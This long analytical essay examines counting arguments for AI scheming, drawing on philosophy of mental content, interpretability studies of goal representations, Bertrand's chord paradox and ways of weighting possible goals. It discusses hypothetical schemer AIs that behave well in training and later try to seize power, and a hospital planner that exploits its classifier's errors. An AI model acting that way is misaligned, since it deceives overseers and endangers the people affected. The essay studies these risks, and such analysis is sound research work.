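A slot that holds *n* bits has at most 2^*n* possible settings, which seems to put a useful limit on the number of goals. With three bits, for example, an AI could store one of at most eight goals.

However, several codes may have the same content. Suppose one of the eight codes makes the AI want gold coins on the episode, two make it want staples over all time, and five make it want paperclips over all time. Schemers then account for seven of the eight codes (87.5%) but two of the three contents (67%). If we swap the numbers of codes for coins and paperclips, schemers account for only three of the eight codes (37.5%) but still two of the three contents.

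If the goal slot were filled at random, counting codes would predict the goal better than counting contents, because a content with five codes would turn up five times as often as a content with one. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* imagines a program that ends with the words "The goal is" and takes its goal from whatever stray bits come next in the computer's memory. Gradient descent doesn't fill the slot at random, but among long-range goals that lead to scheming, the reward may do little to favour one content over another. But the question of how many things an AI could want is about contents.

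The number of codes for each content also depends on the encoding. In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a commenter imagines filling the goal slot of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reasoner, with a random string of bits that encodes a valid goal, where the string's probability depends on its length. He would bet heavily against AIXI ending up with any one peculiar goal. The post's author agrees with the general idea but suspects that no single way of encoding goals is privileged. This is less of a problem for an actual AI with a goal slot, since the network's wiring determines what each code does. But a second training run might produce a network in which the first network's code for staples stands for paperclips, so we would have to compare contents to say whether AIs from the two runs have the same goal.

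Counting goals also requires choosing how finely to divide their contents. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions two standard views of propositions, the things that people believe or desire to be true. On one view, a proposition is a structure built out of concepts, and on the other, it is a set of possible worlds. Suppose one AI wants to make triangles with equal sides and another wants to make triangles with equal angles. A flat triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, so the same possible worlds satisfy both AIs, but the AIs use different concepts. They have one goal if propositions are sets of worlds and two if propositions are built out of concepts. Even if looking inside revealed that one AI measures sides and the other measures angles, we would still have to decide whether they want different things or recognise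 the same thing in different ways.

### Flies or black dots?

We can compare the contents of stored states only if each state has a definite content. Jerry Fodor's frog example is a famous reason to doubt that each does. Suppose scientists find a cell in a frog's brain that fires when a fly passes, making the tongue shoot out. The cell also fires when someone throws a black pellet. If the cell represents flies, the pellet has fooled the frog, but if it represents little black dots, the frog has found what it was after. The scientists could know everything about the cell and its connections without knowing which description is right.

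Fodor used the example to attack the theory of natural selection, since selection can't favour one aim over the other when both lead the frog to catch the same flies. Yet he insisted there had to be a fact about which trait the frog had. Belrose and Pope prefer the reply of the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who rejected Fodor's assumption that the frog has an inner goal with perfectly precise content. They add that contents are always fuzzy because people abstract them from regularities in behaviour.

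Even imprecise contents can be distinct: whatever the frog's cell represents, it doesn't represent herons. If Rosenberg is right, we can't count goals as finely as we like, but we may still be able to count them coarsely. "Paperclips" and "staples" seem different enough to count as two goals. "Coins on the episode" and "coins over all time" are harder to separate, since the same coin-detecting state could belong to either goal. To tell them apart, we would have to look at the rest of the mechanism, such as whether the AI plans for coins it could collect only after the episode ends.

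A theory of how states get their contents might help with the frog. Chalmers sorts the leading theories by how much they rely on information and how much on use. On information theories, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, so a cell that fires at edges with a certain orientation represents those edges. On use theories, a state represents whatever it directs the system's processing and behaviour towards. In the pond, the frog's cell correlates with both flies and dots, and it directs the tongue at both. Chalmers notes that few people expect either kind of theory to be enough by itself, and that use theories often leave many contents undetermined.

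How an AI uses an inner state seems especially important when that state represents a goal. On a standard view, which Chalmers describes, a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. But if the content of an inner state depends on how the AI would act, we still need facts about behaviour to identify that content, and some of the ambiguity in behaviour will carry over to it. Appealing to natural properties might resolve some of this ambiguity, but it requires another contested assumption.

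### Identical AIs in different buildings

Many philosophers also think that contents depend on a system's surroundings, a view known as externalism. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that its lakes and rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid rather than H₂O, even if they are internally identical to people on Earth.

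Suppose two AIs have identical weights, and one works in a building full of gold coins while the other works among brass replicas that its cameras can't distinguish from gold. An externalist could say that one AI wants gold coins and the other wants brass ones. On this view, the two AIs have different goals but the same code, so the number of codes doesn't limit the number of goals when surroundings can vary. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They conclude that an agent's environment partly defines its goal.

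Externalism probably weakens counting arguments less than it might seem to. A counting argument compares the networks that one training process might produce, and we can hold their surroundings fixed. We could also compare what Chalmers calls narrow contents, which depend only on a system's internal states. For "water", he suggests something like "the clear liquid around here". Both AIs would then want the shiny yellow discs around them, so they would share one goal. Comparing narrow contents would also make it easier to predict what the AIs will do. Both would treat gold and brass coins alike if developers moved them to a third building.

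### The hospital planner

An AI might even store a definite objective that doesn't describe what the AI as a whole is aiming at. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that plans operations. It gets several possible plans from a language model, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. This system has something very like a goal slot, since engineers could replace the classifier with one that estimates costs.

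The plans the system chooses depend heavily on what the language model tends to propose, even though it would be natural to say that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits. If the system considers more and more proposals, Belrose and Pope expect it to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, because learning from ordinary medical plans wouldn't lead the classifier to give blackmail an especially good score.

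The hospital planner's goal is better described as few lawsuits than as a low score, because the planner uses the score to choose between plans and doesn't treat a low score as something to bring about. It therefore has no reason to hack the server and change the scores, as a system whose goal was a low score would.

The example shows that finding an objective inside a system isn't enough to identify the system's goal, though the two can match. The hospital planner generates its proposals without regard for the score. An AI that worked out how to achieve its objective, and tried another route when something blocked the first, would be much harder to describe without mentioning that objective. Belrose and Pope accept that a real AI would be unlikely to search as simply as the planner does, but they think it would still select among internal computations by their scores, with similar results.

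They take such cases to support the view that goals are patterns in behaviour. Wentworth objected that a reductionist could instead reduce goals to some mechanism inside the AI, and that this would be just as respectable scientifically or philosophically, though he didn't commit himself to doing so.

Wentworth's suggestion raises the question of which part of the mechanism is the goal. Suppose two hospitals use the same classifier, but one hospital's language model proposes conventional operations and the other's proposes experimental ones. The two systems have the same goal if the goal is the classifier, but different goals if it is everything that determines which plan is chosen. If the goal is the whole network, any two networks that differ at all have different goals.

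### What researchers have found inside

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether they could read a network's goal from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and treated the task as the network's goal. They also trained other programs, called probes, to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both a linear probe and a more flexible one did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that there are so many ways to implement a goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

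The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. A network's weights determine how it sorts every input. If networks trained on the two tasks sort some inputs differently, the weights must contain that difference, and researchers could find it by running the networks on test data. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes may be at fault. The probes may also have struggled because very different weights can do the same job. These networks only sorted points into groups and didn't plan or act, so the result is little evidence about whether an agent would have a goal slot.

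Other researchers have had more success with activations, the temporary values that a network computes as it runs. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that moves through mazes containing cheese. They found 11 channels (sets of activations laid out like a map) that track where the cheese is, and they could steer the network towards different goals by changing a single activation. This resembles a slot in that it required no retraining. But they describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", and they found that it pursues several goals depending on the context. Having 11 channels that track the cheese doesn't give the network 11 cheese goals, so a count of goals can't simply be a count of the places that store them.

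The clearest picture of a planning network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes that decode a network's plans for moving the player and the boxes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then read such plans directly from individual channels. The network's success rate fell by about 58% when they erased the values stored in the 59 plan channels, compared with about 11% for 37 other channels. They could make the network take a different action about 88% of the time by editing the channels for box and player movements.

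The network also has channels that mainly record where the targets are, but these show only where the boxes should go in the current puzzle. The network's general tendency to push boxes onto targets seems to lie in its weights, which start segments of a plan at the boxes and the targets and extend them until they meet. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a particular time, from dispositional ones, which persist when inactive. A network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. A schemer's desire for paperclips would have to persist through long periods of collecting coins, so it may be more like the Sokoban network's general tendency than like its record of the current targets. Taufeeque and colleagues didn't find a separate store of the general tendency that someone could rewrite to give the network another purpose.

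The results for language models are less clear. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on moving through a grid to a goal square. They trained probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activations. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the goal within two steps of its true position on average, even on the largest grids. About 82% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, about 58% were correct on the reconstructed map.

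This can help us distinguish goals, because it separates an AI with a different goal from an AI that is wrong about where things are. But finding the map is easier than using it to control the model. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This affected the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They consider the causal link between the internal map and the model's behaviour an open question.

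The researchers also put keys in some grids. When a key had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. When two routes to the goal square were equally short and only one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The model might have one goal here, two goals, or a goal and a habit. Finding the key on its internal map wouldn't settle which, because the model has to represent the key's location whether it collects the key, avoids it or ignores it.

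### Representing a goal and having one

Chalmers argues that understanding an AI requires knowing its attitudes as well as its concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the AI may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when we know the whole proposition, we may not know whether the AI wants it to be true, believes it or is merely supposing it. Chalmers notes that probes work for belief-like states, but it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals without an independent way of knowing what the goals are.

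*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a model trained on records of goal-directed behaviour. Halfway through the network, a probe could identify the current subgoal with about 50% accuracy, up from 30% in earlier layers. But these subgoals governed the behaviour in the records, and the model may have represented them only to predict what would happen next, without having them as goals of its own.

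*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models contain a small set of "value neurons" that carry information related to reward. Two AIs could have similar value neurons and want entirely different things, even though these neurons might seem closer to goals because they concern how well things are going and not only what is there. For example, these neurons might become more active whenever an escape looked more likely, both in a schemer that wants paperclips and in one that wants staples.

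Chalmers proposes a more ambitious tool, thought logging, which would list an AI's attitudes as they occur. His example is a chess program whose log includes the goals of winning the game and of moving its queen to a certain square. With a complete and accurate log, developers could look up whether an AI wanted paperclips or staples.

Counting the entries in a log of an AI's attitudes wouldn't be enough to count its goals. A chess program wants to move its queen only as a means of winning, so the log would also need to record the AI's reasons to show what it wants for its own sake. Chalmers suggests including these reasons. He also points out that an AI may have infinitely many attitudes, because a system that believes one claim arguably also believes that either that claim or some other claim is true. Any finite log therefore needs a rule for what to include. Its entries must also be written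 in some language, and an AI's goals may not correspond neatly to any sentence in ours.

### From one AI's goal to the number of possible goals

Access to an AI's inner workings could settle some disputes that behaviour leaves open, such as whether an AI that has only ever collected coins contains a mechanism that will switch it to staples at step T. Even then, someone would have to interpret the mechanism. Inspection could also distinguish an ordinary coin collector from the AI that supposedly hates coins and always takes the action it ranks worst, which observing their behaviour could not. But developers would find only that the second AI gives coins low numbers and picks the action with the lowest total. A better interpretation is that these numbers are penalties and both AIs want coins.

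The counting argument is also about all the goals that training might have produced, so finding paperclips in one AI's slot doesn't tell us how many other things could have been there. We could at least list the codes that a clean slot can hold and find out what each one does, though training might never produce some of them. We couldn't make such a list for a messy AI. Researchers could instead train many AIs and look inside each one. If they could do that reliably, they could see how often training produces a schemer rather than infer it from the number of possible goals.

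## Is the count arbitrary if there are no inner goals?

Suppose that researchers train many AIs, look inside them and find no stored objectives, only large collections of habits. They could still say that one AI wants coins and another wants paperclips, as a way of summarising what each one does. But people can summarise the same behaviour in more or less detail, so it may seem that the researchers could arrive at any number of goals they liked. In full, the argument runs as follows:

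1. If AIs have no inner goals, their goals are patterns in their behaviour.
2. There are many ways to divide behaviour into patterns.
3. No way of dividing it is better than the others.
4. Different divisions give different proportions of schemers.
5. So the proportion of schemers is arbitrary.

The count seems partly arbitrary, but some ways of dividing up goals are better than others, and some changes to the division don't change the proportion. If the count were entirely arbitrary, a counting argument would fail even if the principle of indifference were sound, because its result would depend on a choice that nobody could justify.

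### Goals without a goal slot

An AI without a goal slot might still have goals that aren't patterns in behaviour. John Wentworth suggested identifying goals with some other mechanism inside the AI. The AI might also have no goals at all. Belrose and Pope note in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that Alex Rosenberg and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland deny that mental states can truly be about anything, which implies that nothing really has goals. If so, there is no proportion of schemer goals that could be arbitrary. The counting argument would then have to be about something else, such as networks that behave well in training and seize power afterwards.

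The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends a position in between in *Real Patterns* (1991). He holds that beliefs and desires are patterns we can find by taking "the intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent that believes and wants things. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could then predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to every cell over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out the best move. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but it is far quicker.

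Dennett doesn't think such a pattern needs a matching structure inside the system. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird represents them. Similarly, an AI might reliably pursue coins without storing the objective anywhere. He also thinks such patterns have causal power. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" would probably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what the sign leads people to believe explains this better than the colour of its letters.

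Belrose and Pope list Dennett among the philosophers who accept some form of goal reductionism, so his account is a good place to see what a reductionist can say about which patterns to count.

### Which patterns are real?

Dennett explains his test for real patterns with six pictures made of dots. The same process printed all six, each with ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form black bars. He then let random noise change some of the dots. One picture was almost perfect, while another had so much noise that nobody could see the bars.

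Sending an exact copy of a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if every dot is listed. If the picture is of bars with little noise, it is shorter to send "black and white bars" and a list of exceptions. If there is a lot of noise, the list of exceptions is so long that mentioning the bars saves nothing. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

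We can apply this test to goals. Suppose an AI has chosen between left and right a thousand times, so a full record takes 1,000 bits. The rule "it goes towards the nearest coin" correctly predicts 950 of the choices. If stating the rule takes 50 bits and identifying each exception takes 10, the rule and its 50 exceptions take 550 bits, fewer than the full record, so the pattern is real. "It goes towards the nearest magnet" correctly predicts only half of the choices, and listing its 500 exceptions would take 5,000 bits, more than the full record.

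This is enough to show that some ways of dividing behaviour are better than others. Saying that the AI wants magnets rather than coins is more than a choice of scheme. Dennett makes a similar point about astrology. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in people's lives, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

The test still accepts too many goals. "Coins until 2040, then staples" might take 70 bits to state instead of 50, but the goal and the same 50 exceptions together are far shorter than the full record. Any number of grue-like goals would pass too. McAllister, a philosopher of science, raised this kind of problem for scientific data in general. Data contain many patterns, and he argued that an influential account by James Bogen and James Woodward gave no coherent way to tell which of them are evidence of something in the world.

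A more demanding test might measure what a pattern adds to those we already know. Martínez helped to derive a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given certain other information. If we already have the rule about coins, adding a clause about 2040 doesn't shorten the description of a record that ends in 2030. That is a reason to leave the clause out when we describe this AI, but not a reason to think that training couldn't produce an AI to which it applies. A counting argument is about what training could produce.

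### One observer's goal is another's noise

How much detail a description should include depends on what it is for. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and expects fewer errors. Brown says his pattern is more real, but Jones replies that he makes just as much money with less work.

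Suppose Jones and Brown are watching the AI that chose between left and right. Jones's rule is that it wants coins, which takes 50 bits to state and predicts 50 of its choices wrongly. Brown notices that 40 of these mistakes happened on Tuesdays, when the AI went towards staples. His rule, "coins, but staples on Tuesdays", takes 80 bits and leaves only 10 exceptions. With the exceptions included, Jones's description takes 550 bits and Brown's takes 180, so Brown's is shorter if they need an exact description and Jones's is shorter if they don't. Jones would say that this AI has the same goal as one that collects coins every day, while Brown would count two goals.

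The purpose of the description can settle this. A company that delivers coins to the AI needs to know about Tuesdays, but someone who wants a rough idea of what the AI does all year may not. Besides accuracy, Dennett mentions how easily we can spot a pattern, how much effort we can spend on calculation and how dangerous errors would be, none of which is arbitrary.

A counting argument is meant to predict what training will produce, so two goals are worth distinguishing if gradient descent might favour one over the other. How likely training is to produce an AI could well depend on whether the AI cares about anything beyond the episode, but it probably doesn't depend on whether the AI prefers red paperclips to blue ones. This gives us a reason to prefer some lists of goals to others, but we need to know something about training before we can draw one up.

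A way of dividing up goals that is right for one purpose may be useless for assigning probabilities. For example, a company deciding whether to release an AI may only care whether it will try to seize power. That leaves two possibilities, and treating them as equally likely would give a 50% chance of an attempt. As Belrose and Pope point out, the same reasoning gives any event a 50% chance, since it either happens or doesn't.

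Sometimes a purpose doesn't even pick out one description. Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, interpreting a person called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can put his mistake down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Some interpretations are simply wrong, and their defenders have to invent increasingly far-fetched excuses. But Dennett thinks two interpretations could be equally reliable and still disagree about crucial cases, with no deeper fact to settle which is right, so the choice between them would be up to the observer.

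For an AI, the crucial disagreement might be about whether it will seize power. One observer would call it a schemer, and the other a helpful AI that sometimes behaves oddly. Because a mistake here is so dangerous, developers have good reason not to treat an attempt to seize power as noise. But before any attempt, both interpretations fit the AI's past behavior equally well, so the danger doesn't tell developers which one to believe.

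### Could we use the finest division?

Dividing behaviour as finely as possible would avoid the need to choose a purpose. Two AIs would then count as the same only if they gave the same output for every possible input. For a system with a limited number of inputs and outputs, this gives an exact count that doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

An example from Belrose and Pope shows why this wouldn't help. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers with up to four digits each, using only 992 problems. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these are correct on all 992 training problems, and the share of those that are also correct on more than half of the other problems is too small for standard software to compute. A counting argument therefore implies that the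 network will fail on new problems, but it learned to add.

Nothing about this count is arbitrary, yet it leads to a false prediction. So a count of goals may be a poor guide to training even if it isn't arbitrary.

The finest division also doesn't divide behaviours into goals. Almost all possible assignments are random, in the sense that no description of one is much shorter than a full list of its answers. By Dennett's test, they contain no significant pattern, so there would be little point in describing them as the behaviour of an agent that wants something. To count goals, we have to group behaviours or ignore some differences between them, and the finest division does neither.

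### Counting goals to measure power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals for a different purpose: to design an AI that protects people's power without needing to know what those people want. Their measure of a person's power is roughly the number of goals the person could attain. They define a goal as a set of states of the world, which the person attains by reaching any state in the set.

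For each goal, they take the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, reduced somewhat if it would take a long time. They raise this number to a power greater than 1, add up the results for all goals and take the logarithm to base 2. They suggest squaring, which gives

power = log2(C1² + C2² + ... ),

where C1 is the person's discounted chance of attaining the first goal, C2 their chance of attaining the second, and so on. If someone can attain any of *k* goals for sure and without delay, their power is log2 *k* bits.

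Suppose someone can get either a drink or a book. If the listed goals are "a drink" and "a book", they have log2 2 = 1 bit of power. If we replace "a drink" with "tea" and "coffee", and "a book" with "a novel" and "an atlas", and they can choose any of the four, they have log2 4 = 2 bits, even though their options are the same and only the list of goals has changed.

Splitting goals raises the score only if the person can choose between the new goals. Suppose the drinks machine picks tea or coffee at random and a librarian picks the book at random. The person then has a one-half chance of attaining each of the four goals. Each goal contributes 1/4, for a total of 1, so splitting the goals lowers the score from 1 bit to log2 1 = 0 bits.

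Heitzig and Potham also require that adding a goal the person has no chance of attaining, such as owning the Sun, leaves the score unchanged. A counting argument could similarly exclude any goal that training has no chance of producing. But anyone could still inflate the count by splitting the goals that training could produce.

If we split every goal into the same number of equally attainable parts, all scores rise by the same amount and the AI's choices don't change, but uneven splitting can change them. Suppose the AI can give someone access to either ten drinks or ten books. If the list names every drink separately but has only one entry for "a book", the drinks score log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the books score 0, so the AI would favour the drinks because of how somebody wrote the list.

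Heitzig and Potham worry that a list of goals could distort the measure, by mistake or through manipulation, because it might divide some goals into many more variations than others. As an alternative, they propose treating each possible state of the world as exactly one goal. This stops anyone from splitting drinks more finely than books on the list, but the result still depends on which states the AI's model of the world distinguishes. If the model records which drink someone has but not which book, drinks will again count for more. They mention the model's level of detail as something that could go wrong.

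### Even and uneven splitting

Uneven splitting affects counts of schemers in the same way. Suppose only four goals would earn full reward in training: two non-schemer goals (coins on the episode and reward on the episode) and two schemer goals (paperclips over all time and staples over all time). Half are schemer goals, and this stays true if we split each of the four in two.

Suppose we replace "paperclips" with ten goals, one for each of ten colours of paperclip. Then 11 of the 13 goals are schemer goals. Suppose we also replace "coins on the episode" with ten goals, each of which ignores coins in a different situation that never comes up in training, such as an earthquake or an eclipse. All ten earn full reward, and 11 of the 22 goals are now schemer goals.

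| Goals on the list | Non-schemer goals | Schemer goals | Share of schemer goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Each of the four split in two | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Paperclips split into ten | 2 | 11 | 85% |
| Paperclips and coins both split into ten | 11 | 11 | 50% |
| Only coins split into ten | 11 | 2 | 15% |

If we split every schemer goal into *b* goals and every non-schemer goal into *a* goals, we multiply the ratio of schemer to non-schemer goals by *b*/*a*. Starting from equal numbers, someone could make schemer goals 99% of the list by splitting them 99 times as finely as non-schemer goals.

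A defender of the counting argument might reasonably insist on using the same rule for all goals. But as the example of the ten yes-or-no questions showed, the same rule can still split schemers' goals more finely than non-schemers'. A rule that allows exceptions for situations absent from training would also increase the number of non-schemers' goals, so which count grows more depends on the rule.

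The arbitrariness argument works only if sensible ways of dividing goals give substantially different proportions. If they all gave a share of schemers between 80% and 95%, the choice would hardly matter. The range in the table is much wider, but it includes splitting paperclips by colour, which isn't sensible if the aim is to predict training. The lists of deadlines considered earlier are harder to dismiss. Counting by single steps and counting by powers of ten are both natural ways to divide time, and they gave shares of 81% and 33%.

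### Why endless lists have no proportions

With a finite list, we can at least work out the proportion once we have chosen how to divide the goals. If the list never ends, even that isn't enough. Suppose there is a schemer goal for every whole number *n*, "paperclips until *n* years after training", and a non-schemer goal for every *n*, "coins on the episode, except when exactly *n* birds are watching". (Assume that there were no birds in training, and that all of the schemer goals reach far enough into the future to make scheming worthwhile.)

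If we list schemer and non-schemer goals alternately, the share of schemer goals approaches one half. If we list two schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, it approaches two thirds. Both lists eventually include every goal exactly once, just in a different order. We can get any share between 0 and 1 by changing the order.

To get a definite proportion, we need a measure, which gives each goal a size, rather than a plain count. A measure can't treat every goal on an endless list equally. If every goal had the same positive size, the total would be infinite, and if every goal had size zero, the total would be zero. For the sizes to add up to 100%, some goals have to be given more than others, and someone has to decide which goals get more.

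Goals that vary continuously can be treated equally, but what counts as equal treatment depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose AIs differ only in how patient they are. An AI with a discount factor of *d* values a coin at the next step *d* times as much as a coin now, a coin two steps away *d*² times as much, and so on. A coin at every step from now on is worth 1/(1 − *d*) coins now, which we can call the AI's horizon. If *d* is 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and if *d* is 0.9999, the horizon is 10,000 steps.

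Now suppose that *d* can be anything from 0 to 0.9999 and that only AIs with a horizon of more than 100 steps are patient enough to scheme. If we spread probability evenly over discount factors, about 1% of these AIs would scheme. If we spread it evenly over horizons, about 99% would. Both calculations include the same goals, and the same ones lead to scheming in each, so we couldn't choose between the calculations using any rule for telling goals apart.

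### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous example of this problem in 1889. Draw a triangle with three equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle, and then choose a chord of the circle at random. (A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle.) What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three ways to work this out:

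- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the chord is longer than a side only if the second point is on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- Choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out from the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
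- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

One method spreads probability evenly over the chords' endpoints, another over their distances from the centre, and the third over their midpoints, though all three seem to treat the possible chords equally.

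In 1973, the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that the answer shouldn't depend on the circle's size or position, since the problem doesn't specify them. If people throw straws from far away onto a floor with a circle drawn on it, the chords the straws make should follow the same pattern whatever the circle's size and position. Only the second method meets this condition, so Jaynes concluded that the answer is 1/2. But in 2015, Alon Drory argued that Jaynes's principle can support any of the three answers, depending on how we imagine producing the chord. For example, throwing darts to choose midpoints gives 1/4, and using a spinner to choose an endpoint and then a direction gives 1/3.

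The May 2026 forum post that compared descriptions of minds to map projections uses Bertrand's problem against counting arguments about AI. Its author argues that "random" has no meaning until we know something about how the sampling works. Someone who says most possible goals are unfriendly to humans has chosen a way to lay out the possibilities, and the answer may depend on that choice, as it does for chords.

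This seems right, but it doesn't show that the probability of a schemer is arbitrary. The chord problem has a definite answer once we know that the chords are chosen by throwing darts. Training is also a definite process, and it produces schemers with some frequency whether or not anyone can describe the space of possible goals. An estimate of that frequency is arbitrary only if we try to work it out from the goals alone.

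### Are friendly goals rare on almost any measure?

A commenter on the same post replied that it only moves the problem up a level. The commenter argued that there are many ways to lay out the possibilities, but minds that value human happiness take up much of the space in almost none of them. The post's author answered that this is a counting argument about counting arguments and is open to the same objections. To say that "almost all" measures have some property, we would need a way to measure sets of measures, and there are many ways to do that too.

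The commenter then suggested a more definite approach, which was to consider every possible setting of the weights in an enormous network, with each weight stored to a fixed number of digits. Some settings would produce a superintelligent AI, and presumably only a tiny fraction of those AIs would be friendly. The author agreed that this was a more reasonable place to start, but compared it to counting possible DNA sequences. The author supposed that only a tiny fraction of the sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet natural selection has produced legs many times.

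A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gave a more modest version of the reply, claiming that most goals differ from human values on every measure that seems reasonable or that we can define reasonably well. This version doesn't require measuring sets of measures. It could also be informative, since measures that disagree about some things can agree about others. For example, none of Bertrand's three methods makes a long chord more likely than a short one.

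A critic in the same discussion asked why this reasoning wouldn't also rule out much of what AI already does well. For instance, language models can follow instructions in many languages even when they learned to do so from English examples. There must be a great many ways for a network to learn from those examples and still fail in French. If such failures are the majority on every reasonable measure, then an outcome isn't likely just because it is in the majority.

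Friendly goals could be rare on every reasonable measure without schemers being common. A training saint that wants only gold coins on the episode, for example, is neither friendly in any interesting sense nor a schemer. A defender of the counting argument has to claim instead that, on every reasonable measure, most goals that earn full reward lead to scheming. The patience example suggests this is false, because spreading probability evenly over discount factors seems about as reasonable as spreading it evenly over horizons.

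### Where will Bob eat?

Carlsmith's own doubts about strict counting would apply even if the set of goals were finite and the boundaries between them were clear. In his restaurant example, Bob has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant nearby. The probability that he ate Chinese food is 10/11, or about 91%, if all the restaurants are equally likely, but 50% if the two cuisines are equally likely. Everyone can agree on the number of restaurants and still disagree about the probability, because Bob may like Mexican food better.

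Carlsmith adds that the number of restaurants still matters somewhat, because more restaurants means more variation in quality. Suppose Bob likes both cuisines equally and always goes to the best restaurant. If the restaurants vary in quality independently, and neither cuisine tends to be better, the probability that the best one is Chinese is 10/11. But if the ten Chinese restaurants are branches of one chain and all serve the same food, the probability is 1/2. The ten branches therefore count as one restaurant when predicting Bob's choice.

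This suggests that we should count two goals separately to the extent that training could favour one without favouring the other. Ten goals that differ only in the colour of paperclip should probably count as one, because whatever makes training likely to produce an AI that wants red paperclips would do the same for blue ones. The same may be true of paperclips and staples. Helping people and maximising profits seem more independent, since different parts of an AI's training might encourage each.

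Carlsmith's hazy counting argument doesn't depend on an exact proportion, because it concludes only that we should give scheming substantial weight. Changing the share of schemers on a list from 85% to 50% would therefore not refute it.

But whether there are "lots of ways" to become a schemer can also depend on how we divide goals. We could turn Carlsmith's example of a model that wants its builders to get raises into a thousand possibilities by naming a different employee in each one. That wouldn't make such a model any more plausible, because all thousand require the AI to care about someone's salary, which is unlikely.

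Schemers' goals also depend on shared conditions. Training has to produce a goal that reaches beyond the episode, and the AI has to conclude that scheming is a good way to pursue it. If the probability that both happen is 20%, the probability of a schemer can't be higher than 20%, whether there are ten things a schemer could want or a million. But because a schemer could want almost anything, training doesn't have to produce one particular long-term goal, so the probability needn't be much lower than 20%. This reasoning works just as well if we count all long-term goals as one. It requires an estimate of how likely training is to produce any long-term goal, which the number of such goals doesn't provide.

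Belrose and Pope's parody about memorising training data also has a hazy version, which many researchers once found plausible. Before anyone had trained large networks, it would have been sensible to take the risk of memorisation seriously. Experiments later gave people a good reason to stop worrying about it. The comparison shows that evidence about training can override even an enormous number of possibilities, and Carlsmith's hazy argument allows for this.

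## Weighting goals instead of counting them

Splitting paperclips into ten colours raised the share of schemer goals from 50% to 85% because each colour counted as much as wanting coins. Suppose we instead give each of the four original goals a weight of 25%, and divide paperclips' 25% among the ten colours. Schemer goals then make up half of the total weight however many colours we list. We no longer have to decide whether wanting red paperclips and wanting blue ones are two goals or one, as long as the weights of the variants add up to the weight of the original goal.

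Weights also help when there are infinitely many goals. If one goal gets 1/2, another 1/4, another 1/8 and so on, the weights add up to 1, and the schemers' share of that total is the same whatever order we add them in.

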